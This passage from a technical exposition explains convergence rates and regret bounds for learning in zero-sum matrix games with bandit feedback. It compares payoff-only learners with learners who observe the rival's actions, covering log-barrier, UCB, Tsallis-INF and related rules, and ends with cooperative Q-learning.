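Telling a fair coin from one with a small bias b takes on the order of 1/b² tosses, so each toss contributes evidence of order b². In these games the bias is of order δε. Over T rounds, the row player's evidence about the sign of ε is therefore of order

(δ₁ε)² + (δ₂ε)² + … + (δ_Tε)²,

where δ_t is the column player's departure from equilibrium in round t. The row player can identify the game reliably only once this sum reaches a constant of order 1.

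Now suppose a pair of learning rules guarantees a gap of order t^(−a) in every round. A departure of δ by the column player produces a gap of at least about δ/3, so δ_t can be at most of order t^(−a). By round T the row player must also be able to determine the sign of ε when ε is of order T^(−a), or its own gap would be too large in one of the games. Putting both into the sum gives

T^(−2a) × (1 + 2^(−2a) + … + T^(−2a)), which is of order T^(−2a) × T^(1−2a) = T^(1−4a).

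If a is greater than 1/4, this shrinks to zero and the row player never collects enough evidence. The fastest possible rate is therefore t^(−1/4).

At a gap of 0.01, for instance, δ and ε are both about 0.01 and each round contributes evidence of about 10^(−8), so the players need on the order of 100 million rounds. They need so many because the closer one player is to equilibrium, the less information the other gets from each round. If the column player always played column 1, δ would be 1/2 and 40,000 rounds would be enough, but the column player would be far from equilibrium the whole time.

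The proof holds even if the learners share random numbers and the column player sees the row player's actions. The only restriction is that neither player's strategy may depend on the actions the column player drew. Fiegel and colleagues consider this reasonable because the column player already knows its equilibrium strategy in these games and has nothing to learn from its own draws. They needed an explicit restriction because "no communication" is hard to define. A player could, in principle, send messages by choosing odd strategies that change the other player's payoffs.

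### Rare exploration and the expected gap

The calculation assumed that the gap is small in every round. If only the expected gap has to be small, the players can do better by exploring heavily in occasional rounds.

Suppose both players explore in round t with probability t^(−b) and otherwise play their best estimate of the equilibrium. Exploring produces a gap of order 1, so it adds a term of order t^(−b) to the expected gap. By round t they have explored about t^(1−b) times, and an ordinary low-regret rule run on those rounds gives an estimate with a gap of order t^(−(1−b)/2). The two terms are of the same order when b = 1/3, which makes the expected gap of order t^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues proved that payoff-only learners can't achieve a faster rate in expectation.

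After a million rounds, such players have explored about 15,000 times and still explore once in a hundred rounds. Their expected gap is about 0.02, ignoring constants, but half of it comes from the exploration rounds, when they play very badly. A firm that sets prices this way might still be concerned about those rounds, even though the average gap is small.

Measures that give more weight to rare large gaps have slower rates. For the root-mean-square gap, the best rate is t^(−1/4), which players achieve by exploring with probability t^(−1/2). The best rate is also t^(−1/4) for a guarantee that covers all rounds at once with high probability, which rules out rare large gaps altogether.

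The players have to explore at the same time. If the row player explores while the column player plays its equilibrium strategy, the row player learns nothing from its payoffs. Fiegel and colleagues coordinate exploration by giving both players the same random number between 0 and 1 before the first round. Each player starts a running total at that number, adds each round's exploration probability, and explores whenever the total passes a whole number. The players never have to communicate again, but they aren't fully independent because they share the initial number.

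Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The rounds between explorations serve only to satisfy the guarantee, and in almost all of them the players have to compute an average strategy, which last-iterate methods were meant to avoid.

### Closing the distance to the limit

The first payoff-only rules with guarantees for actual play were far slower than these limits. In 2023, Cai, Luo, Wei and Zheng obtained rates of t^(−1/8) with high probability and t^(−1/6) in expectation. In 2025, the same four, cited here as Cai and colleagues, improved the high-probability rate to t^(−1/5) by taking a rule whose average play converges quickly and having players play that average.

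Each player runs Optimistic Hedge privately and, in step t, plays the average of all the strategies the private rule has proposed so far. The private rule needs to know how its proposals would have fared against the rival's latest proposal, and the rival is playing an average too. With gradient feedback, the player can work this out. Payoffs are linear in the rival's strategy, so if ū(t) lists the expected payoffs of the player's actions against the rival's average in step t, the payoffs against the latest proposal are

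u(t) = t·ū(t) − (t − 1)·ū(t − 1).

The private rule then behaves exactly as if the players were using its proposals directly, and with gradient feedback the strategies in use converge as fast as the average, at a rate of order 1/t.

Payoff-only learners must estimate ū(t) by repeating the same strategies for many rounds, and the formula multiplies their errors by t. Cai and colleagues therefore make step t last about t⁴ rounds, with a share 1/t of random play. Each action is then played about t³ times, which leaves an error of about t^(−3/2). Multiplying by t raises it to t^(−1/2), which is just small enough for the private rule to work. The gap after n steps is of order 1/n, but n steps take about n⁵ rounds, so the gap after T rounds is of order T^(−1/5).

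Fiegel and colleagues also gave a rule that doesn't compute averages. They changed the game slightly by adding a penalty of weight τ (tau) for strategies far from uniform. The changed game has a single equilibrium, and after T rounds the strategies in use are within a distance of order 1/(τ√T) of it. That equilibrium has a gap of order τ in the original game. Setting τ to T^(−1/4) makes both the distance and the gap of order T^(−1/4).

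However, the players must know T when they start. If T is 100 million, the guarantee in the last round is 0.01, ignoring constants, but after a million rounds it is still 0.1, three times the target of t^(−1/4). A guarantee for a single round chosen in advance also isn't worth much because, as Cai and colleagues point out, the players could run any low-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and play its average in round T.

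### The log-barrier

Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both the shared random number and the need to know T. Their penalty is the log-barrier, the sum of log(1/x_i) over a player's actions, where x_i is the probability of action i. The penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

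The log-barrier also changes how a player reacts to importance-weighted estimates. Suppose a player with a learning rate of 0.1 tries an action that has probability 0.01 and loses 1. The estimated loss is 1/0.01 = 100. Under an exponential rule such as Exp3, the action's weight falls by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so one unlucky round nearly eliminates the action. Under the log-barrier update, one loss has the same proportional effect on a rare action as on a common one. Here the reciprocal of the probability grows by 0.1 × 100, from 100 to 110, so the probability falls only from 0.01 to about 0.009, apart from small adjustments for the penalty and to keep the probabilities summing to 1.

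Because of this stability, the players can weaken the penalty gradually instead of fixing it in advance. In round t, the penalty's weight is of order t^(−1/4), apart from a logarithm, and the learning rate is of order t^(−3/4). Each round, the penalty reduces the squared error by a fraction of order t^(−1/4) × t^(−3/4) = 1/t, while sampling noise adds an amount of order t^(−3/2), the square of the learning rate. These two effects balance when the squared error is about t^(−1/2), so the error is about t^(−1/4). With high probability, the gap is of this order in every round, up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound.

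Fiegel and colleagues proved the same rate for games where players make several moves without fully knowing the state of the game, provided the players remember everything they have seen and done. They didn't work out the constants, but they expect them to be high in theory and conjecture that they would be reasonable in practice.

### Why seeing the rival's action isn't enough by itself

Players who see each other's actions can estimate each cell of the payoff matrix and play the equilibrium of the estimated matrix. Their play approaches the true equilibrium at the rate t^(−1/2) only if they keep reaching every cell. Players who stay close to equilibrium rarely use the actions outside it, so they get very little data on some cells.

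The obvious remedy is to add some random play. Hait and colleagues analysed a rule in which each player mixes a share α of uniform play into the estimated equilibrium. With d actions each, this adds up to about 4α to the gap. Errors in the estimated matrix add a term of order d/(α√t), which grows as α shrinks because the rare cells then get less data. The best choice of α balances the two terms and gives a gap of order √d·t^(−1/4). This exponent is no better than payoff-only learners can achieve, even though these players see every action.

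Another remedy works for a gambler choosing among slot machines. The gambler tries them all and drops each one as soon as the data show that it can't be the best. Any machine still in use is then nearly as good as the best, so the gambler loses little by exploring. In games this can fail even if there is a pure equilibrium, as Hait and colleagues show with the following example. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and ε is small, positive and unknown.

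| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | ε |
| Row 3 | 0 | −ε | 0 |

The pair (row 1, column 1) is an equilibrium, and (row 3, column 3) is nearly one, with a gap of 2ε. To measure that gap, the players have to find out what row 2 earns against column 3 or what row 3 earns against column 2. Both of those pairs have a gap of 1 + ε, so a player who eliminates bad pairs drops them early and never learns ε. A gambler can learn how good a slot machine is by playing it, but to learn how good a pair of actions is, players in a game have to play other pairs, which may be very bad.

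Optimistic rules, which favour actions that might turn out well, have achieved an average gap of order t^(−1/2) with observed actions since 2020. But they occasionally choose bad actions to gather data, and a 2024 result shows that they fail to converge in the last iterate even with a single player.

### Exploring in proportion to what it costs

In May 2026, Hait and colleagues reached a rate of t^(−1/2) with a rule that has players explore an action less the worse it looks. The players divide the game into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of an epoch, each player does the following.

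1. It averages the payoffs in each cell over the previous epoch to get an estimated matrix Â, with 0 for any cell that never came up.
2. It finds the equilibrium of the game in which the row player maximises, and the column player minimises, xᵀÂy − γ·Σ log(1/x_i) + γ·Σ log(1/y_j). The number γ (gamma) is proportional to one over the square root of the epoch's length, apart from logarithms.
3. It plays its part of that equilibrium in every round of the epoch.

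Both players see the same actions and payoffs, so they calculate the same payoff matrix and equilibrium without communicating. They make these calculations only 20 times in a million rounds.

The log-barrier terms determine how much the players explore. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the row player uses action i with probability

x_i = γ ÷ (dγ + s_i),

where s_i is how much less action i seems to earn than the player's whole mix. Take ten actions and γ = 0.01. An action that looks as good as the mix gets a probability of 0.1. One that seems to earn 0.5 less gets 0.017, and one that seems to earn 1 less gets 0.009. The expected cost of exploring an action, its probability times its shortfall, is always below γ. Uniform exploration gives the worst action as much random play as the best.

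The danger is that a rare action may be better than it looks, because its estimate rests on few visits. In the single-player version of the argument, the error in action i's estimate is at most β/√x_i, where β is of order t^(−1/2). By the formula above, the action appears to earn less than the mix by γ/x_i − dγ. The player's true gain from switching to it is therefore at most

dγ − γ/x_i + β/√x_i.

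As x_i gets smaller, the apparent shortfall γ/x_i grows faster than the possible error β/√x_i, so the last two terms together never exceed β²/(4γ), however rare the action. Since β and γ are both of order t^(−1/2), the whole expression is too, and the player can't be missing much payoff.

The estimates come from the previous epoch, when the action may have had a different probability. If the action was much rarer then, the error could be much larger than the formula allows. Most of the technical work in the proof is showing that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 16d from one epoch to the next, which also requires the log-barrier. In a game, both players' strategies change at once, which introduces further factors of d. The final bound on the gap is of order d²/√t and holds with high probability in all rounds simultaneously.

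### Ten million rounds of security games

Hait and colleagues tested their rule on two security games from a public benchmark, in which one mobile defender protects targets on a seven-by-seven grid against several stationary attackers. One game has 61 actions for one player and 21 for the other, and the other game has 39 and 35. They averaged the results for each game over ten runs of ten million rounds each.

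They compared the new rule with five others. Four were payoff-only rules, two by Cai and colleagues (2023 and 2025) and two by Fiegel and colleagues (2025 and 2026). The fifth was the rule with uniform exploration, which uses the rival's actions. The new rule had the smallest gap in both games. For most rules, the slope of the gap after the first 10,000 rounds roughly matched the theoretical exponent.

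The comparison with uniform exploration shows that how a player uses its observations matters. The comparisons with the payoff-only rules are harder to interpret, because those rules differ from the new one in design as well as information. The two theorems are stronger evidence that seeing the rival's action helps, since the lower bound applies to every payoff-only rule.

Hait and colleagues used settings from the theory where they could and otherwise tuned them for stable performance. With the theorem's constant and a 5% chance of failure, γ would still be above 1 after ten million rounds of a game with ten actions per player, and play would be nearly uniform. The experiments used larger games and presumably smaller values of γ, so they support the method but are a weaker test of the bound.

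### The number of actions

Hait and colleagues suspected that the large factor d² wasn't necessary. A few months later, Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, reduced it to √d, which is the best possible order.

Zhang's rule returns to the idea of playing an average. Each player updates a private strategy but plays a public one, which is a weighted average of its private strategies so far and a reliable starting strategy. To update the private strategy, the player needs to learn what its actions would earn against the rival's private strategy, but its payoffs come from games against the rival's public one. A player who sees the rival play column j can correct for this by multiplying the payoff by the ratio of column j's probability under the rival's private strategy to its probability under the rival's public one. It can compute both probabilities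 because the two players share the same record. A player who sees only its own payoffs doesn't know which column the rival played, so it can't make this correction, and the rule of Cai and colleagues uses t⁴ rounds per step for estimation instead.

Large ratios would make the corrected payoffs very noisy, so when they occur, the players give that round less weight and reduce the private probabilities that have grown too large relative to the public ones. Each phase halves the guaranteed bound on the gap, and within a phase the gap never exceeds 1.25 times the bound at the start. The rule needs only a few operations per action in each round and doesn't build an estimate of the matrix.

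### How many rounds for a gap of 0.01

The next table converts the bounds into numbers of rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column includes the factors that depend on d, the number of actions each player has, with d = 10.

| Rule | Sees the rival's action | Order of the gap | Rounds, exponent only | Rounds, ten actions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payoff-only rule, 2023 | no | √d·t^(−1/8) | 10^16 | 10^20 |
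| Playing the average, 2025 | no | d^(1/5)·t^(−1/5) | 10^10 | 10^11 |
| Log-barrier, 2026 | no | d²·t^(−1/4) | 10^8 | 10^16 |
| Shared exploration schedule, 2025 (expected gap) | no | √(2d)·t^(−1/3) | 10^6 | 9 × 10^7 |
| Estimated equilibrium with uniform exploration | yes | √d·t^(−1/4) | 10^8 | 10^10 |
| Hait and colleagues, 2026 | yes | d²·t^(−1/2) | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| Zhang, 2026 | yes | √d·t^(−1/2) | 10^4 | 10^5 |

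Judging by the exponents alone, players who see their rival's actions need 10,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01. Players who see only their own payoffs need a million rounds to reach that gap in expectation, and 100 million to guarantee it with high probability. The advantage of seeing the rival's actions grows with the precision the players want. For a gap of 0.001, it would cut the number of rounds by a factor of a thousand for the expected gap and a million for the high-probability guarantee.

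The comparisons in the last column are less clear-cut. The factor d² for the log-barrier rule comes from Zhang, who derived it from the proof. Although that rule has the best possible exponent, with ten actions each its guarantee at this precision is weaker than that of the older rule that plays the average. Its guarantee is better only at gaps below about d^(−7), or one ten-millionth. The bound of Hait and colleagues isn't clearly better here than the one for payoff-only players who share an exploration schedule, although it covers every round and the payoff-only bound covers only the expected gap. Zhang's bound is about a thousand times better than either.

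The table omits constants, and those in the guarantees are huge. For the shared schedule in a two-by-two game, the guarantee stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, for about the first 40 billion rounds. With the settings in Zhang's proof, ten actions each and a 5% chance of failure, the first phase alone lasts at least 48 million rounds and only lowers the guaranteed gap from 2 to 1. The constant in the lower bound for the expected gap is only 1/472. The theorems determine how the number of rounds grows as the target gap shrinks, but they don't predict how long a real pair of learners would take.

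### Which games and which players

The slowdown for payoff-only learners arises with mixed equilibria, because a rival playing its equilibrium mix makes several of the learner's actions equally good. Ito and colleagues showed in 2025 that if a game's only equilibrium is in pure strategies, payoff-only learners can also reach a rate of t^(−1/2) in actual play. Hait and colleagues caution that this bound contains constants that depend on the game and can be arbitrarily large.

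What payoff-only players observe also matters. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, obtained a rate of t^(−1/4) for players who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as prices. These players see the exact payoff of the strategies they choose. In a matrix game, this would mean seeing the expected payoff of the two mixed strategies, without the noise from drawing actions, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

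For payoff-only learners, the rate t^(−1/4) extends to some Markov games, in which the players' actions also change the situation they face next. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved this for players who see the current state but not each other's actions, provided that every state keeps recurring however they play. The previous rate under the same assumption was about t^(−1/9). The players learn a small matrix game in each state, whose payoffs include an estimate of the next state's value. They revise these estimates only after every state has come up at least once, so that no state's game changes repeatedly between visits.

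The rate t^(−1/2) for players who see each other's actions applies to two-player zero-sum matrix games in self-play, where both players follow the same rule. One important case is learning from preferences, where a system shows a user two options, asks which is better and looks for an option, or a mix of options, that does well against all the others. The system chooses both options, so it always knows both actions and can make both players follow the rule. Independent players can't be sure of either. If a rival never plays a column during an epoch, the player has no data on that column, and the rule of Hait and colleagues treats every payoff in it as 0.

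## Playing against an arbitrary opponent

Outside self-play, an opponent may do anything. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives the example of someone defending a computer system, who has to learn how well each defence works against each kind of attack and can't control the attacker. Such an opponent may never come near equilibrium, so it makes more sense to judge the learner by its own earnings. In some games, seeing the opponent's actions reduces what the learner loses over T rounds from order √T to order log T.

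### Choosing a benchmark

No learner can keep its external regret below order √T against every opponent, even if it knows the payoff matrix and sees every action. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies tosses the same biased coin in each of 10,000 rounds, and the coin is equally likely to have a 0.505 or 0.495 probability of heads. A learner who knew the bias would earn 100 on average by always showing the right side. Without knowing the bias, it does best by showing whichever side has come up more often so far, which earns about 48, so its external regret is about 52. For longer games, the opponent can shrink the bias like 1/√T, and the regret then grows like √T. Maiti and colleagues proved that this √T growth occurs in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed.

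But this learner has done well. It won 48 in a game whose value is 0, so its Nash regret is −48. An opponent can't raise Nash regret just by being unpredictable, because the benchmark is the value of the game, which is fixed.

Pure-strategy maximin regret is easy to keep low in a game with no pure equilibrium, because the benchmark is then lower than the value of the game. If the gap is Δ, then after T rounds the payoff-only rule Tsallis-INF falls short of the benchmark by at most 8√(mT) + 2 − Δ·T, where m is the number of the learner's actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. For any T, this bound is at most 16m/Δ + 2, which is 34 in matching pennies, so the measure is more interesting in games with a pure equilibrium.

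The lower bound of order √(KT) for slot machines doesn't rule out slower growth of Nash regret in a fixed game, because its proof uses a different set of machines for each T, with the best machine's advantage shrinking as T grows. If the machines stay the same as T grows, a gambler can keep the total loss to order log T. The results below concern whether a learner in a fixed game can do about as well when an opponent chooses the column.

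### A bad row that payoffs don't reveal

Ito and colleagues (2026) used the following game to show that a learner who sees only their own payoffs sometimes can't. The table gives the learner's average payoffs.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | −1 |

The payoff in any single round is either +1 or −1, so an average of 0 means the learner is equally likely to win or lose, and an average of −1 means it is certain to lose. The value of the game is 0, which the learner can guarantee by always playing row 1. But the learner doesn't know whether it is playing this game or the one with the two rows swapped.

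Suppose the game lasts T = 1,000,000 rounds and the opponent plays column 2 with probability 1/√T, or once in a thousand rounds on average. Row 1 wins with probability 0.5, and row 2 with probability 0.4995. Even if the learner played row 2 in every round, its share of wins would have a standard error of 0.0005, as large as the difference between the rows. A learner who divides its play evenly between the rows loses 500 on average. Better payoff-only rules still have losses of order √T. In at least one of the two games, they lose at least √T/12, which is 83 here.

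The opponent loses nothing by doing this, because both columns are equally good for it against row 1. The noise also matters, because if payoffs were exact, the first −1 would show the player which row is bad.

A learner who sees the columns can ignore column 1, where the rows don't differ. In column 2, the bad row always loses and the good row loses only half the time. The learner can start with either row and switch if it loses the first 20 rounds in which the opponent plays column 2. If it started with the bad row, it loses 20 in total. If it started with the good row, its chance of switching by mistake is less than one in a million, which adds less than 1 to its expected loss. For other values of T, the learner needs about log₂T column 2 rounds instead of 20.

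No opponent can make this learner lose more, because the bad row lowers the learner's payoff only when the opponent plays column 2, and every round in column 2 also gives the learner evidence.

### Optimism about uncertain payoffs

That rule works for one pair of games. O'Donoghue and colleagues adapted the upper confidence bound (UCB), a general method for choosing among slot machines, to all matrix games. In a game with m rows and k columns, the learner does the following in each round.

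1. For each cell, it takes the average payoff so far and adds a bonus of √(2·log(2T²mk)/n), where n is the number of visits to the cell.
2. It calculates the equilibrium of the matrix of these upper bounds and plays its part of that equilibrium.

With high probability, every upper bound is at least the true payoff, so the value of the optimistic matrix is at least the true value. If the learner's expected payoff in some round is well below the true value, the bonuses in the cells it is likely to reach must still be large. Playing that round shrinks the bonus in the cell it reaches. The bonuses over n visits to one cell add up to order √n, so Nash regret is at most of order √(mkT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

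A learner that sees the opponent's actions can still do badly if its rule for choosing its own actions is unsuitable. Thompson sampling, which is popular for multi-armed bandit problems, draws a matrix at random from the learner's current beliefs and plays the equilibrium of that matrix. O'Donoghue and colleagues tried it on a game with rows (r, 0) and (0, −1), where r is 1 but the learner initially thinks that 1 and −1 are equally likely. If the opponent always plays column 2, the learner never finds out what r is. In half the rounds, on average, it draws r = −1 and plays each row with equal probability. It therefore plays row 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time, so its expected regret over T rounds is T/4.

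A random draw is sometimes too pessimistic. Lin (2025), in *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved that a rule can add random noise to the upper bounds and still have the same order of regret as UCB.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also ran 1,000-round simulations of a random game in which the learner had ten actions and the opponent five. One opponent, "nature", drew its actions from a mix that changed at random every 50 rounds. The other knew the payoff matrix and the learner's strategy, and always chose the action that was worst for the learner. The table also includes K-learning, another optimistic rule, which derives its bonuses from the learner's beliefs about the payoffs.

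| Rule | Uses the opponent's actions | Average payoff against nature | Average payoff against the worst column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | no | 1.092 | 0.180 |
| UCB for matrix games | yes | 0.995 | 0.299 |
| K-learning | yes | 0.935 | 0.421 |
| Thompson sampling | yes | 0.787 | 0.027 |

Exp3 earned the most against nature because it adapts to nature's current mix. Both optimistic rules earned more than Exp3 against the hostile opponent. The simulations don't isolate the value of seeing the opponent's actions, because the rules also differ in other ways. For example, K-learning and Thompson sampling start from a prior belief about the payoffs.

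O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no rule could achieve logarithmic regret in fixed games against all opponents. Later work has shown that Nash regret can grow almost that slowly when learners see the opponent's actions.

### Games with a pure equilibrium

Ito and colleagues changed one step of UCB to get Maximin-UCB, in which the learner plays the single row whose lowest upper bound is highest, instead of a mix of rows. With high probability, the upper bound of whichever cell comes up is then at least as high as the pure-strategy benchmark. A cell whose payoff is Δ below the benchmark can therefore come up only until its bonus falls below Δ, which takes at most about (6·log T)/Δ² visits. The learner loses Δ on each visit, so it loses at most about (6·log T)/Δ on that cell in total.

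This bound holds in every matrix game and against every opponent. If the game has a pure equilibrium, the bound also applies to Nash regret. The game with the hidden bad row has one such cell, with Δ = 1, so the learner's loss is of order log T.

Payoff-only learners can also achieve logarithmic regret if the pure equilibrium is strict, meaning that either player would do strictly worse by deviating alone. Ito and colleagues proved this for Tsallis-INF. Suppose the learner has two rows and would lose Δ_r by leaving the equilibrium, while the opponent would lose at least Δ_c. If the opponent leaves its equilibrium column in C rounds to mislead the learner, this can add regret of order √(C·log T/Δ_r). But it also raises what the learner's equilibrium row earns by at least C·Δ_c. The first effect outweighs the second only when C is fairly small, and the difference never exceeds the order of

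(log T)/(Δ_r·Δ_c).

In the game with the hidden bad row, Δ_c is zero, so the opponent loses nothing by misleading the learner. Even when Δ_r and Δ_c are both positive, a payoff-only learner can't avoid a loss of order 1/(Δ_r·Δ_c) in some games if T is large enough. In self-play, Tsallis-INF has a bound that depends on 1/Δ_r + 1/Δ_c, which is much smaller when both are small.

Maximin-UCB uses more information, but its guarantee isn't always better. Ito and colleagues compared the two rules in two games, where ε is a small positive number.

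| Learner's payoffs | Tsallis-INF | Maximin-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (0, 1) and (−1, −ε) | log T | (log T)/ε |
| Rows (0, ε) and (−1, 1) | (log T)/ε | log T |

In both games, row 1 and column 1 form the equilibrium. In the first game, row 2's payoff against column 2 is only ε below the benchmark, so Maximin-UCB may need about 1/ε² visits to that cell, ignoring logarithmic factors, before it can rule out row 2. Tsallis-INF compares the two rows directly, and row 1 has a much higher payoff than row 2 against either column.

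In the second game, the opponent gives up only ε by playing column 2 against row 1, and row 2 has a payoff of 1 in that column. The opponent can therefore make row 2 look attractive to a payoff-only learner while giving up very little. An observing learner can tell that the high payoffs come only from column 2 and that row 2 loses badly against column 1. It is not yet known whether a single rule for observing learners can achieve both bounds.

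The constants in the theorem for Tsallis-INF are large, and Ito and colleagues didn't try to reduce them. In the first game, the logarithmic guarantee is better than the ordinary order-√T guarantee only after about 900,000 rounds.

### Mixed equilibria and the failure of standard rules

If the equilibrium is mixed, the learner has to find the right probabilities, and well-known rules can lose order √T while doing so. Maiti and colleagues showed this with several two-by-two games. In the first game's payoff matrix, each entry is the learner's chance of winning 1.

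| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

The value of the game is 1/2, and the learner can guarantee it only by playing row 1 two thirds of the time. If the opponent plays each column half the time, both rows win half the time, so a learner that looks only at how well its rows do cannot discover that two thirds is the right share. If the rows were swapped, the right share would be one third, but the rows would still do equally well. Any share the learner settles on is therefore wrong in at least one of the two games. The opponent can then shift its mix by an amount of order 1/√T, which is too small for the learner to notice, and the learner loses order √T.

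This argument covers payoff-only rules and also Hedge, which ignores which column its payoffs came from.

If a learner plays the equilibrium of its estimated matrix, its strategy after t rounds is off by order 1/√t, even if it sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix every round. An opponent who always best-responds can use that error to make the learner lose order 1/√t in round t, which adds up to order √T over T rounds.

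UCB adjusts too slowly when the opponent changes strategy. In a game with rows (2/3, 0) and (0, 1/3), the opponent can stay close to equilibrium for half of the T rounds and then start best-responding. By then, UCB's bonuses have moved the learner's strategy away from equilibrium by order √(log T/T), and it moves back by only about T^(−3/2) per round, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner therefore keeps losing for a constant fraction of the rounds, for a total loss of order √(T·log T).

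### Small adjustments near equilibrium

In the remedy that Maiti and colleagues found, the learner stays near the estimated equilibrium while responding to each of the opponent's actions. It first works out which rows the equilibrium uses, then repeats the following steps, which are described here without logarithms.

1. After n rounds, it calculates the equilibrium strategy of its estimated matrix and draws a box around it, with a width of order 1/√n. The box is large enough to contain the true equilibrium strategy.
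2. For the next n rounds, it plays only strategies in the box. Whenever the opponent plays column j, it shifts a little probability, of order 1/n, towards the rows that do well in column j according to the estimated matrix.
3. It then updates the matrix and draws a smaller box.

A learner who adjusts its strategy in this way within a region of width w has regret of order w·√n over n rounds, compared with the best fixed strategy in the region. Here w is of order 1/√n, so the regret is bounded by a constant. The region contains the true equilibrium strategy, which earns at least the value of the game, so Nash regret over these n rounds is also at most a constant.

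The estimated payoffs are still off by order 1/√n. But the learner uses them only to compare strategies within the box, and those strategies also differ by order 1/√n. The resulting error is of order 1/n per round and again adds up to a constant.

For example, after 10,000 rounds the box is about 0.01 wide. Over the next 10,000 rounds, a learner who adjusts within the box loses about 1, while one who stays at a single point in it could lose about 100. Because n doubles each time, T rounds contain about log T repetitions. Including the logarithmic factors omitted earlier, the total Nash regret is of order log²T.

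The learner can make these adjustments only if it sees which column the opponent played, since it has to look up that column in its estimated matrix.

For games of any size, Maiti and colleagues needed a learner who also sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix in every round. Their bound can grow exponentially with the number of rows the equilibrium uses, although simulations with up to 100 actions per player showed no such growth. For informed learners, they proved a bound only for two-by-two games. It is of order

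(log T)/Δ³ + (log²T)/Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or column. They tested this version against three opponents for up to 100 million rounds. Its regret grew more and more slowly, while that of UCB and Exp3 approached growth like √T.

### From two-by-two games to all finite games

In larger games, if the opponent avoids some columns, the learner knows some parts of the matrix much better than others, so a single box width no longer suits all of the learner's adjustments. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (September 2026) solved this with a rule called Optimistic Payoff Balancing.

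The learner treats any cell with few visits as if its payoff were 1, the highest possible. This can mislead the learner, but it loses at most 2 on each visit, and each visit brings it closer to a proper estimate of the cell's payoff. The number of visits required is of order log²T, so the total loss from these mistakes is also of that order.

The learner then picks a reference strategy from the middle of the set of strategies that might be equilibria. Some games have many equilibria, and a strategy at the edge of the set would leave no room to adjust in some directions.

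At an equilibrium, the learner's strategy earns the same against every column that holds it to the value of the game, so the learner tracks the differences between its payoffs against these columns. It keeps each difference within a narrow range if it has measured the payoffs well, and within a wider range if it hasn't. Each time the opponent acts, the learner shifts its strategy towards whatever does well against the column just played, while keeping the differences within these ranges.

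The learner loses more from its mistakes when the ranges are wide. But for a range to stay wide over many rounds that depend on it, the opponent must keep avoiding some columns. The opponent's play is then unbalanced, and the learner earns more than the value of the game by adjusting to it. The proof shows that this surplus offsets the losses from the poor estimates.

The resulting Nash regret is at most C·log²T, where the constant C depends only on the payoff matrix. The bound holds in every finite matrix game, and the learner doesn't need to know T. It holds even if the opponent knows the matrix and sees the learner's mixed strategy before choosing its own.

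However, C can be enormous. The rule leaves out any row whose probability in the reference strategy is below a threshold, and this threshold falls very slowly as the planned number of rounds grows. With two rows, it starts at 25% and falls below 10% only when the planned number of rounds has more than a thousand digits. With fewer rounds planned, the rule may leave out a row that the equilibrium uses 10% of the time. The theorem shows that an informed learner can achieve this rate, but a practical rule would need different settings.

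### Guarantees that cover every game

The logarithmic bounds are for a fixed game. If a guarantee has to cover all games at once, the known rules that estimate the matrix can do worse than payoff-only rules, because they have to learn about m·k cells instead of m actions. With ten actions on each side, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the bound for UCB is about 9,741, which guarantees very little because the largest possible loss is 10,000. The corresponding bound for Exp3 is 679 and doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has.

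A learner who observes the opponent's actions can also use Exp3, but may have to choose between guarantees on external regret and Nash regret. Maiti and colleagues left open whether one rule can keep external regret to order √T while its Nash regret in fixed games grows only as a power of log T.

The choice between Exp3 and UCB matters most against weak opponents. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe an opponent in rock-paper-scissors who plays scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. An Exp3 player learns to play rock almost always and earns about 0.4 per round. A UCB player learns to play all three moves equally often and earns nothing on average, although it has seen every move the opponent made. If the opponent switches to paper, the Exp3 player loses nearly every round until it adapts, while the UCB player still breaks even.

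## Teams with a common reward

When all players receive the same payoff, nobody gains by misleading anyone. The players only have to find a good joint action and settle on it. Claus and Boutilier compared the two kinds of learner in such games, with the payoffs unknown to both kinds, and found that those who saw their partner's actions learned only slightly faster.

### Ten for a match, nothing otherwise

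The learners in this comparison use a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of what each choice pays. An independent learner that chooses action a and receives reward r updates

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α·(r − Q(a)),

where α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error it corrects. A joint-action learner also sees the partner's action b and keeps a separate estimate for each pair:

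Q(a, b) ← Q(a, b) + α·(r − Q(a, b)).

It can't choose the pair, though, only its own half of it. So it counts the partner's past actions, as in fictitious play, and averages its estimates over the resulting frequencies Pr(b):

value of a = Σ over b of Pr(b)·Q(a, b).

Both kinds of learner then use Boltzmann exploration, which makes their choices probabilistic in the same way as smoothed fictitious play. They choose each action with probability proportional to exp(value/T), and the temperature T falls over time, so their choices become less random.

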